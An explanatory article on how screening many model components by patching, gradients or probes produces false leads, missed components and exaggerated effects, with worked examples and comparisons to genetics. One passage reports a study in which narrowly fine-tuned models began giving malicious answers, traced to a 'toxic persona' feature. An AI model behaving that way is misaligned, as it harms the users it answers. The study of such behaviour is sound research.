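# Selection bias in interpretability studies that screen many model components and explain the top scorers

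## Why researchers screen components first, and what can go wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. A large language model has too many parts to study each one closely, so researchers usually start with a screen. They compute a quick score for every part and use it to choose a few for closer study. Geneticists search the genome for variants linked to disease in much the same way. In both fields, some candidates score high by chance in the data used, and the score alone can't distinguish them from the ones that matter.

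### Heads, neurons and features

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each add their output to a running vector at every token position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that a researcher can split a prediction into contributions from individual parts because the layers add to this vector instead of replacing it.

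An attention head is a model component that moves information between token positions. For each token, it assigns weights to the tokens up to that point, then copies a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions into the current one. One well-studied type is the induction head. If a text contains "Jane Smith" and later "Jane" again, an induction head at the second "Jane" puts its weight on "Smith", which makes "Smith" more likely to be the next word.

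Each layer also has a feed-forward block made of neurons. A neuron computes one number, called its activation, at each token position. Researchers also use "activation" for whatever any other part of the network computes on a given input. Neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated concepts. The network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another.

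A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to undo this packing. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept. Heads, neurons and features are all components, parts of a network that a researcher can score and intervene on separately. The tools for studying them have become very large. Google DeepMind (2025) trained more than 1 trillion parameters to build an open set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, the biggest of which has 27 billion parameters.

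### Measuring what one component does

To find out whether a component matters for some behaviour, researchers compare two matched prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that does not. In *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), one prompt names the city Barcelona and leaves the model to fill in the country, which is Spain. The other has the same layout but names Beijing, so the answer is China.

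In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on the Beijing prompt and stores the activation of every component. The researcher then runs it on the Barcelona prompt, but replaces the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its stored Beijing activation and lets everything downstream recompute. Finally, the researcher compares the output with that of an ordinary Barcelona run. If "Spain" has become less likely, the head was carrying information about the city that the answer depended on. If nothing has changed, the head was either irrelevant or replaceable.

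In symbols, let M be the model, x the first prompt, x′ its partner, n(x′) the activation of component n on the partner, and L a measure of the output, such as the negative log-probability of the right answer. The effect of patching n on this pair is

I(n; x, x′) = L(M(x, with n set to n(x′))) − L(M(x)).

A positive value means the patch made the right answer less likely. A component's effect size is the average of these values over a stated set of prompt pairs. Closely related methods include ablation, which in its simplest form sets a component's activation to zero, and steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes patching as one of the field's foundational techniques.

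Patching every component takes a lot of computation, because each patch needs its own run of the model. For one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, so the total is roughly 2.6 million neurons times 1,024 positions. A laboratory that could run the model 1,000 times a second would need a month to patch every node on a single prompt pair, and more than eight years for 100 pairs.

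Attribution patching avoids most of this. It estimates the patching effect of every node at once using gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in each activation. For each prompt pair, it needs two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The estimates are poor for some components.

### From millions of components to ten

A typical study scores all components, ranks them, and then tries to explain what the top few do. Kramár and colleagues check the ranking before that last step by patching the highest-ranked nodes one at a time, which exposes any whose gradient estimate was too high.

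In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated why a model given further training on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They screened 2.1 million features by how much each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts rose after the bad training. They took 1,000 features with a large rise, steered the original model with each one, and kept the 10 that most strongly produced malicious answers while the text stayed coherent. They then interpreted each of the 10 by looking at the documents on which it was most active, and labeled one a "toxic persona". Steering the badly trained models away from that feature suppressed the malicious answers, which is good evidence that it has a causal role. The evidence on the size of its effect is weaker, because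 the ranking and the steering tests relied on the same 44 prompts.

Other studies follow the same plan with a different score. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets the output of each candidate attention head to zero, ranks the heads by how much more this harms one family of tasks than any other, and examines the top one, three and five heads. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) fed the activity of 348,160 neurons into a classifier that predicts whether a model's answers are false. The classifier retained between two and nine neurons, depending on the model and the question set. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a similar typical use of their visualisation tool, in which a user picks a head that is extreme on some metric and then browses examples of what it does.

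### The parallel with genome-wide association studies

People's genomes differ at millions of places, and these differences are called variants. A genome-wide association study tests variants one by one for a statistical link with a disease or a trait such as height, and it needs no prior hypothesis about which ones matter. Early studies tested about 500,000 variants and the largest recent ones nearly 10 million, according to *15 years of genome-wide association studies and no signs of slowing down* (Loos, 2020). Researchers then study the strongest associations more closely, first using statistical tools to look for the variant or gene responsible and later running laboratory experiments.

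Geneticists learned early that they could not trust a list of top hits without further checks. Loos credits a 2007 study by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British research collaboration, with showing that reproducible discoveries require large samples, a second stage of data for replication, and a threshold that allows for the number of tests. The accepted threshold became 0.00000005, the conventional 0.05 divided by one million independent tests, as *The Architecture of Risk for Type 2 Diabetes* explains. Geneticists also publish the results for variants that did not make the list. The field's main public database holds more than 625,000 leading associations and 85,000 datasets that cover every variant in an analysis, according to *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog*.

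Even a reliable hit can have a misleading rank. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, analysed 209 traits and found that genome-wide studies do not rank variants by how much they affect the trait. A variant's rank depends partly on how common it is in the population, which is largely due to historical chance.

Interpretability has few such conventions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of progress and open problems in that field, says statisticians could still contribute methods for testing many hypotheses at once to studies that screen thousands of neurons.

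The comparison with genomics has limits, some of which favour the interpretability researcher. *Genetic Polymorphisms in Rheumatoid Arthritis* stresses that a genome-wide study detects association and does not demonstrate cause. Geneticists cannot exchange one variant in a hundred thousand living people to see the effect, but a researcher studying a network can exchange any activation, as often as needed, while holding the rest of the input fixed. Data are also cheaper. Some genetic studies now draw on more than a million participants, whereas another thousand prompts cost almost nothing, so interpretability researchers have little excuse for skipping replication.

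A researcher who writes a hundred prompts about cities and countries chooses the distribution they come from. Participants in a genetic study, by contrast, belong to a population that exists whether or not anyone studies it, even if recruitment distorts the sample (Loos puts participants of non-European descent at only about 10%). New prompts from the same template can confirm that a head matters for that template, but they cannot show what else the head does. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. They found that on ordinary text it also links the two tokens in a year such as 1776 and links the fragments of long words. Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions.

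### False leads, exaggerated effects, missed components

Choosing components by their scores distorts a study in three ways. It lets in false positives, components that score high without having the property researchers are looking for. It exaggerates effects, because a component is more likely to be chosen when chance has raised its score. It also misses components that have the property but score low.

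*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how screening can produce false leads. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. The paper's version uses BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. The analysis ran 300 film-review sentences through this network and tested many directions of activation in each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. A number of them passed the usual significance test. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove these findings. The paper also describes harder cases, in which effects are larger than chance would predict but no larger than those in a randomised network.

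In genetics, a variant's estimated effect tends to be smaller in a replication study than in the study that discovered it. This exaggeration in the discovery study is called the winner's curse (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023, *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*). Something similar may have happened with the hallucination neurons. When Cavus and colleagues switched off the neurons they had selected, the share of correct answers fell by 2.4 percentage points on one question set and 0.9 on another, much less than the effects in the original report. But they also used different models and stricter labels, so selection may not be the cause.

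Missed components are the hardest of the three to notice. Kramár and colleagues observe that patching the top-ranked nodes exposes false positives, but finding a node that the screen wrongly ranked low requires patching every node. In one model in the hallucination study, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three question sets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The classifier could have selected quite different neurons and predicted false answers about as well.

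### An example with 1,000 heads

We can count the errors exactly in an invented example. Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, and a researcher wants to know which of them contribute to some behaviour. 950 heads contribute nothing, so patching any one of them has a mean effect of 0 over all prompt pairs of the relevant kind. Each of the other 50 has a true mean effect of 0.2. The researcher sees only each head's average effect over 100 prompt pairs.

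These averages are noisy even though the network itself gives the same output every time for the same prompt. The noise comes from the choice of prompts, since a head may matter a good deal on one pair and push the wrong way on the next. In the example, the effects of any one head scatter around its true mean with a standard deviation of 1, five times the size of a real effect. An average over 100 pairs is much steadier. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between such an average and the true mean, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

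1 / √100 = 0.1.

The researcher keeps every head that scores at least 0.2. For a head with no effect, that cutoff is two standard errors above the true mean. Averages over 100 pairs closely follow a bell curve, and about 2.3% of a bell curve lies at least that far above the centre, so 950 × 0.023 ≈ 22 of the heads with no effect pass. The scores of the 50 heads with a true effect of 0.2 are centred on the cutoff, so about half of them pass.

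| True mean effect | Heads | Chance of scoring at least 0.2 | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 2.3% | 22 | 928 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| All heads | 1,000 | | 47 | 953 |

So the shortlist has about 47 heads, of which 25 are real and 22 are false leads.

The 2.3% is also the p-value of a head that scores exactly 0.2, and every other head on the shortlist has a smaller one. A p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, which here means that the head's true mean effect is 0. Of the 47 heads on the shortlist, 22 are false leads, or 47%, so a p-value of 2.3% does not mean a 2.3% chance of being a false lead. The p-value describes only how heads without an effect score, while the share of false leads also depends on how many such heads there are. In this model they outnumber the real ones by 19 to 1. With 50 such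 heads instead of 950, the same cutoff would let through about one.

The same example shows the other two distortions. All 25 real heads on the shortlist have measured effects of 0.2 or more, although the true effect of each is exactly 0.2, so as a group they look stronger than they are. The 22 false leads also have measured effects of at least 0.2, but their true effects are 0. The other 25 real heads are among the 953 that nobody will examine. They contribute as much to the behaviour as the 25 on the shortlist and missed the cutoff only because of the prompts the researcher happened to draw.

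These counts are averages over many imagined repetitions of the study, and the number of false leads in a single run could easily be 18 or 27. Unlike in the example, the heads in a real model have effects of different sizes, and several may perform the same function. The example also uses true patching effects as scores, whereas a researcher who screens with attribution patching has to deal with approximation error as well as noise.

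## What cheap screens measure and where they err

Some screens estimate how changing a component would affect the output. The standard one is attribution patching. Other screens record how a component's activation varies with the behaviour, without changing the model. The OpenAI team that found the "toxic persona" feature began with this kind of screen. Both kinds can rank the wrong components highest, though for different reasons.

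### How attribution patching makes its estimate

Take one component and one prompt pair. Call the component's activation on the first prompt a, its activation on the partner prompt a′, and the difference δ = a′ − a. Hold everything else about the first prompt fixed, and let f(a) be the output measure L as a function of this one activation. The patching effect is then

f(a + δ) − f(a).

Instead of running the model again to get this number, attribution patching uses an approximation from calculus. Close to a, a smooth curve nearly coincides with its tangent line, so

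f(a + δ) − f(a) ≈ δ · ∇f(a),

where ∇f(a) is the gradient at a. If a neuron's activation is 2 on one prompt and 5 on the other, and its gradient is 0.1, the estimate is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. For a head, whose activation is a list of numbers, the same multiplication runs entry by entry and the results add up.

The estimate is exact if f is linear between a and a + δ. Many steps in a transformer are nonlinear, including the calculation of attention weights and each neuron's activation function. The error can also be larger when δ is larger, so Kramár and colleagues recommend the method for small components such as heads and neurons, and are less sure that it works for whole layers.

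Their version also takes the absolute value of the estimate on each prompt pair before averaging, so positive and negative estimates cannot cancel. An effect size keeps the signs, so the two measures can differ a lot. In the earlier example of 1,000 heads, suppose each head's effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The average absolute effect is then 0.80 for a head with a true mean of 0 and 0.81 for a head with a true mean of 0.2. With 100 prompt pairs, the standard error of these averages is about 0.06, so a screen on absolute values could not distinguish the two heads. But it would find heads with large effects that change direction from pair to pair, which a signed average hides.

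### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token up to that point, which gives each token a score. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. When one score is far above the others, its weight is saturated, meaning it is already so close to 1 that a small change in the score barely changes it.

Suppose a head divides its weight between two tokens, and one token's score is 6 higher than the other's. Softmax gives that token a weight of 0.998, and the slope there is only 0.0025 per unit of score. Patching in a query that puts its score 2 below the other's lowers the weight to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The tangent line predicts a change of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small. The head would rank near the bottom of the screen even though the patch moves most of its weight to the other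 token.

The same calculation works well in the opposite direction. When patching turns a deficit of 2 into a lead of 6, the tangent line predicts a change of 0.84, and the true change is 0.88. A screen can therefore miss different heads depending on which prompt of the pair it starts from. Weights very close to zero also cause errors, because a gradient taken at the starting point gives almost no sign of the change to come. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

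AtP\*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose, computes the troublesome step exactly. For each query or key, it calculates the attention weights that the patch would produce, then multiplies the change in those weights by a gradient. In the example, this replaces the estimated change of −0.02 with the true change of −0.88. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra runs of the model. On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, in a 12-billion-parameter model, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

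### Effects that cancel

A component affects the output directly, through what it adds to the running vector, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to the addition. These effects can have opposite signs, and when they nearly cancel, a modest error in one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

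AtP\* handles this with GradDrop. For each layer in turn, GradDrop zeroes the gradient that flows back through that layer and recomputes every estimate. It then averages the absolute values of the results. If the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one layer, the estimate rises to 1.00 when that layer's gradient is zeroed. In a model with 20 layers, the neuron's score would rise from 0.01 to about 0.06, which is still below the true 0.10 but may be enough to get the neuron onto a list for exact patching.

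To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop improved most and divided each one's direct effect by its total effect. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which means other paths cancelled most of the direct effect. The median for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

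GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer. It is most useful for a single prompt pair, because the cancellation tends to depend on the pair and matters less when averaging over many pairs. For studies with many pairs, the paper recommends the attention repair alone for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons. It also provides a statistical test for components that AtP\* still misses. The paper compares ranks, so its comparisons give no evidence that the estimated effect sizes are right.

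### How close the estimates come

An early comparison found that estimated effect sizes agreed poorly with exact ones. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. They used a task of completing Python documentation and a model small enough to patch every edge exactly. When they plotted the exact effects against the estimates, a straight-line fit had an R² of 0.27, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variance. Its slope was 0.53, which suggests that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

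To find out why some edges had outlying estimates, Syed and colleagues gradually moved each edge's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. The effect rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Attribution patching extrapolates from the initial slope, so it overestimated the effect. When attention is saturated, the curve starts flat and steepens later, so attribution patching underestimates the effect. Because the errors go in both directions, multiplying all the estimates by one number can't correct them.

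They also point out that the method gives no information when a study measures a patch's effect by the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs, as some studies do. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum where every gradient, and therefore every component's score, is zero.

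Despite the weak agreement, ranking edges by these estimates recovered circuits (sets of connected components that carry out a task) that researchers had already found by hand. On two of three tasks, it recovered them better than ACDC, a slower method based on exact patching. A screen can rank edges usefully even when it gets their effect sizes wrong, although circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for judging the ranking.

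Agreement between attribution patching and exact patching also differs between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For most kinds of change to the instruction, the estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later layers. For changes to a direction in the instruction, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other kind of change, while exact patching gave a negative effect. Researchers should therefore test attribution patching on a new type of model before relying on its ranking there.

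### Correcting for curvature

The tangent line ignores how the curve bends, and calculus offers a next term that includes it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect as

f(a + δ) − f(a) = δ · ∇f(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

H is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. If the activation is a single number, δᵀHδ is δ² times the second derivative. The full table would be far too large to compute for a big model, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass. On a model with 410 million parameters, the corrected screen took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching.

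The same quantity gives a warning sign. The reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ · ∇f(a)|).

If the first estimate is 0.5 and the correction is −0.3, the corrected estimate is 0.2 and R is 0.6. When R is near 0, bending hardly matters along this patch. When R is around 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate and could cancel or double it.

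Zhang and Wang combine these tools in a procedure called Screen–Flag–Fix, which scores all components by attribution patching, flags those with a high R, and corrects only the flagged ones. In a test on the 410-million-parameter model, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had an error that large. On GPT-2, with a lower threshold of 0.1, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation. That saving depends on which computation is counted, because the numerator of R is twice the size of the one-step correction, so a researcher who has computed R for a component already has that correction. Flagging saves computation when the fix requires more work, such as exact patching or a correction in several steps.

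The several-step correction divides the patch into short segments and computes a new gradient and Hessian term at the start of each. The table shows both versions' average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the factual task, it predicts the next word of a factual statement.

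| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On the factual task most of the error remains even after five steps, so a researcher studying factual recall cannot treat the corrected numbers as effect sizes and still has to patch the leading heads exactly. Another possible remedy is to take the gradient halfway along the patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that the resulting estimates came close to the exact effect at the token position from which the model produces its answer.

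The error depends on the type of component. Across the models that Zhang and Wang tested, the median error of attribution patching was 4% to 7% for attention heads. For neurons, it was 33% to 35% when the patch changed the neuron's input but 4% to 6% when it changed the output, because the patch then comes after the neuron's nonlinear activation function. Researchers can therefore avoid most of the error for neurons by patching their outputs.

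The curvature of that function does not predict the error on the input side. The curvature of the whole network, most of which arises downstream of that function, was between 2 and 66 times as large, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated.

In the same paper, the correction reduced the error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 1.0%, while the error with AtP\* was 2.9%. This is weak evidence about AtP\* as published, because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version from the text of the AtP\* paper. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes under the patch, whereas the original procedure drops one whole layer at a time.

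These errors can keep an important head off a shortlist. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 helps the model notice repeated names and ranks 7th of 144 heads by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 clearly flags it, and the one-step correction moves it to 12th. A researcher who kept the top ten would still miss it unless they followed up on the flag with an exact measurement.

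### Correcting with a few exact measurements

Exact patching of a few components also shows how far off their estimates were. If other components have similar errors, those few measurements can improve the unchecked estimates too. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) turns this idea into a method called Guided-AP.

On a single prompt, the method relies on many components' errors having the same sign. It divides a layer's neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and draws a small pilot sample evenly from all eight. It patches the pilot neurons exactly, takes the median of their errors, and shifts the estimate of every unmeasured neuron by that amount. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons, the method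 lowered the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time to patch more of the neurons with the largest estimates and leaving the other estimates uncorrected.

The correction improves the estimated effect sizes of the many neurons that nobody measured. Both procedures found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so a researcher who only wants a shortlist of ten gains little from the correction here.

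The pilot sample has to be representative. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues also tried calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, which had to be patched anyway. This increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the name task in Gemma-2-9B. The errors of top-scoring neurons are a poor guide to those of other neurons, so studies that check only their top hits should not use those checks to judge the accuracy of the whole screen.

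Guided-AP can also use earlier prompts to correct its estimates. The estimate for a given attention head tends to err in the same direction on every prompt of a task, so averaging across prompts does not remove the error. The method measures heads exactly on a set of calibration prompts, computes each head's mean error, and adds that to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. That reduction is relative to uncorrected attribution patching, a weaker baseline than the one in the single-prompt experiment. The calibration also takes enough compute that it yields a net saving only in analyses of roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts or more.

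The same correction increased the error by 52% on the name task in one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. The likely reason is selection bias. On each calibration prompt, the researchers measured heads in order of their estimated effect, so a head entered the calibration data mainly on prompts where its estimate was large. Its mean error on those prompts may differ from its mean error on all prompts. For the third task, making verbs agree with their subjects, the researchers could not establish any improvement in the averages.

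### Ranking features by how their activations vary

Many studies of sparse autoencoder features rank them without gradients, by how strongly their activations are associated with the behaviour across ordinary prompts. They measure this with correlations, differences between group averages, or a probe, which is a simple model that predicts the behaviour from activations, often by linear regression. The researchers then steer or ablate the top-ranked features. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether such rankings predict the effects of interventions.

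One of their examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which Gemma-2-9B answers "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. FDFI, an association-based method, selected 39 features for this kind of question. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero, an edit only a quarter as large, raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

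Even with a perfect ranking method and unlimited text, observing a model on ordinary prompts would not always reveal what an intervention does, because an intervention can create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Suppose two features always have the same activation, and the output depends on only one of them. The observed data are the same whichever one it is, so no correlation, probe or significance test can distinguish the two cases. But ablating the first feature changes the output only if the output depends on that feature. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves activations in a direction that never varies across the observed prompts, the observations determine neither the size nor the sign of its effect without further assumptions about how the network responds.

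In their experiments, they grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no evaluation group had more than 11 prompts. The differences among 11 prompts span at most 10 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

A researcher with access to the network can compute gradients and so find out what the observations leave open. Guo and colleagues use them to split the gap between a probe's prediction and the first-order effect of the intervention into three parts:

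- A probe fits one slope across all prompts, while an intervention starts from a particular prompt and depends on the slope there. The two differ when the response is curved.
- In ordinary text, other activations rise and fall along with the feature, and a probe credits the feature with their influence. An intervention changes only what the researcher edits. This part also covers edits at token positions that the probe does not read.
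- Ablation removes more from prompts on which the feature is more active. If the output is also more sensitive on those prompts, or less, then multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong answer. Steering adds the same amount everywhere, so this part is zero.

The gap was large in all four models they tested. For the features that FDFI selected, the first-order effect of steering was typically 3% to 5% of the effect predicted from the probe. When they set single features to zero, predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases where the output changed, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe fell below the 50% expected by chance partly because the scoring counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token of the prompt. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features had an effect when measured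 by gradient but little or none when measured by the probe, almost always because they were never active at that position. A probe that averaged over positions removed most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

The difference also changed which features a researcher would pick. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe, in every combination of model and task. The gradient sets also did better than sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models. Guo and colleagues added this comparison after seeing their overall results, but they fixed its design before running it.

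Their gradient method is attribution patching applied to steering and ablation, so it has the same weakness with large changes. It predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly. With steps five times the feature's highest observed activation, the measured response differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Researchers often use large steps to get a visible change in the text, and for those they need to measure the effect directly.

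### Features that predict errors without fixing them

In an October 2026 audit, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues looked for features that predict when two small Gemma 3 models will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, then intervened on those features. Their classifiers used activations at the last token of the prompt and separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, and guessing would give 0.5.

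They then discarded features whose activation depended strongly on superficial matters: the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, or the topic and length of the text. This and some other filters reduced about 81,000 candidates to 2,205, and they picked 55 of those for intervention. They removed each feature, set it to its average, or strengthened it on the questions where it was most active.

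The selected features had some influence. When the researchers edited them at the tokens of the question or the answer options, the gap in score between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one changed by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features. Editing the selected features corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random ones. But across 41,280 interventions at these positions, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 turned a right answer into a wrong one. At the last token, where the classifiers had done well, editing the selected features changed the gap less than editing random ones.

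HalluSAE, an existing method, also selects features that predict errors but are not detectably better for correcting them. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted it to their models, its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775. Randomly chosen features reached 0.761, so careful selection added very little. The HalluSAE features shifted the answer gap by 1.76 on average, far more than the others, but did not correct detectably more errors. Of these features, 95.5% failed the check for superficial influences. The check is strict because it rejects any feature in the top fifth on at least one of four measures. By construction, between 20% and 80% of all tested features would fail it in any one setting, but 95.5% is well above that range.

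A feature that predicts errors may still be useful for flagging doubtful answers, even if it doesn't cause the errors. But a study is mistaken if it uses the predictive score as evidence that the feature causes the errors or that editing the feature would help.

### Errors that more prompts leave in place

More prompts reduce sampling noise. In the example with 1,000 heads, going from 100 prompt pairs to 10,000 would cut the standard error from 0.1 to 0.01.

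Using more pairs doesn't reduce approximation error. Suppose one of the heads with a true effect of 0.2 has saturated attention, so that attribution patching gives it an average estimate of 0.05 over all possible pairs. With 100 pairs, noise would lift its estimate over the cutoff of 0.2 about 7% of the time. With 10,000 pairs, the head would almost never pass, because its estimate would stay close to 0.05.

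A ranking based on association can be wrong even without approximation or noise, because it doesn't measure the effect of an intervention. More prompts from the same template will usually produce the same association. Extra prompts help only if they vary the activations in new ways, for example by separating two features that had always been active together.

These problems need different checks. To estimate noise, a researcher can split the prompts into two halves and compare the rankings. Agreement between the halves is not evidence against the other errors, because those would affect both halves in the same way. To measure approximation error, the researcher can randomly sample components from the whole range of scores and run exact patching on them with the same prompts. A study that makes a claim about steering or ablation needs to carry out that intervention at the strength the claim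 refers to.

### The screens compared

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested another screen, which uses only the weights of a sparse autoencoder and needs no prompts. The aim was to predict how strongly a feature must be steered to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose directions lie close to many others needed less steering, perhaps because steering one of them also moves its neighbours. The rank correlation was −0.546 in the best case and much weaker in others, and it disappeared in the deepest layer tested in one model. The geometry helped to order the features but could not predict the strength required. Khan and colleagues had also preselected features that were more active on relevant prompts and changed the model's output when steered, so their result does not show that weights alone can find the right features in a full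 dictionary.

| Screen | Cost | Quantity measured | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | One run per component and prompt pair | Effect of replacing one activation | Sampling noise only |
| Attribution patching | Two runs and one backward pass per pair, for all components | Straight-line estimate of the patching effect | Median of 4–7% for heads and neuron outputs, about a third for neuron inputs; far larger for some of the most important heads |
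| AtP\* | Under two extra runs for the attention repair; about one extra backward pass per layer for GradDrop | Same effect, with attention weights computed exactly | Fewer important components missed; accuracy of sizes not established |
| Hessian correction | About three times attribution patching | Same effect, allowing for curvature | Median of about 1% for heads and 12–16% for neuron inputs; can overshoot on large patches |
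| Guided-AP | Attribution patching plus a few hundred exact patches per layer, or a calibration set | Same effect, adjusted by measured errors | 17–26% below extra checking on one prompt; can get worse if the calibration sample is unrepresentative |
| Correlation or probe | One run per prompt, no gradients | Association between activation and behaviour | Probe gave the wrong sign, or no effect, for 65–83% of ablations that changed the output |
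| Geometry of feature directions | No runs | How crowded a feature's direction is | Weak to moderate agreement with ease of steering; no effect sizes |

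## How picking the highest scores exaggerates them

Even a screen with no approximation error exaggerates the scores of the components it selects, because every score contains noise from the choice of prompts. This exaggeration is called the winner's curse, and we can calculate its size for a simple screen.

### The size of the exaggeration

Let μ be a component's true mean effect, X its estimated effect on the screening prompts, and s the standard error of that estimate. X follows a bell curve centred on μ. The researcher reports X only if it is at least some cutoff c, which lies

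a = (c − μ) / s

standard errors above the true effect. Now write X = μ + sZ, where Z is the error measured in standard errors. The component passes when Z is at least a. This happens with probability 1 − Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a.

To get the average error of the estimates that pass, integrate zφ(z) from a upwards and divide by 1 − Φ(a). Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The slope of φ at z is −zφ(z), so the integral is simply φ(a), and

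E[X | X ≥ c] = μ + s · φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)).

This is the mean of a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything below the cutoff removed. Forde and colleagues credit the geneticist Garner with deriving this distribution for genome-wide association studies. The added term is always positive, so selection exaggerates scores on average, whatever the true effect is.

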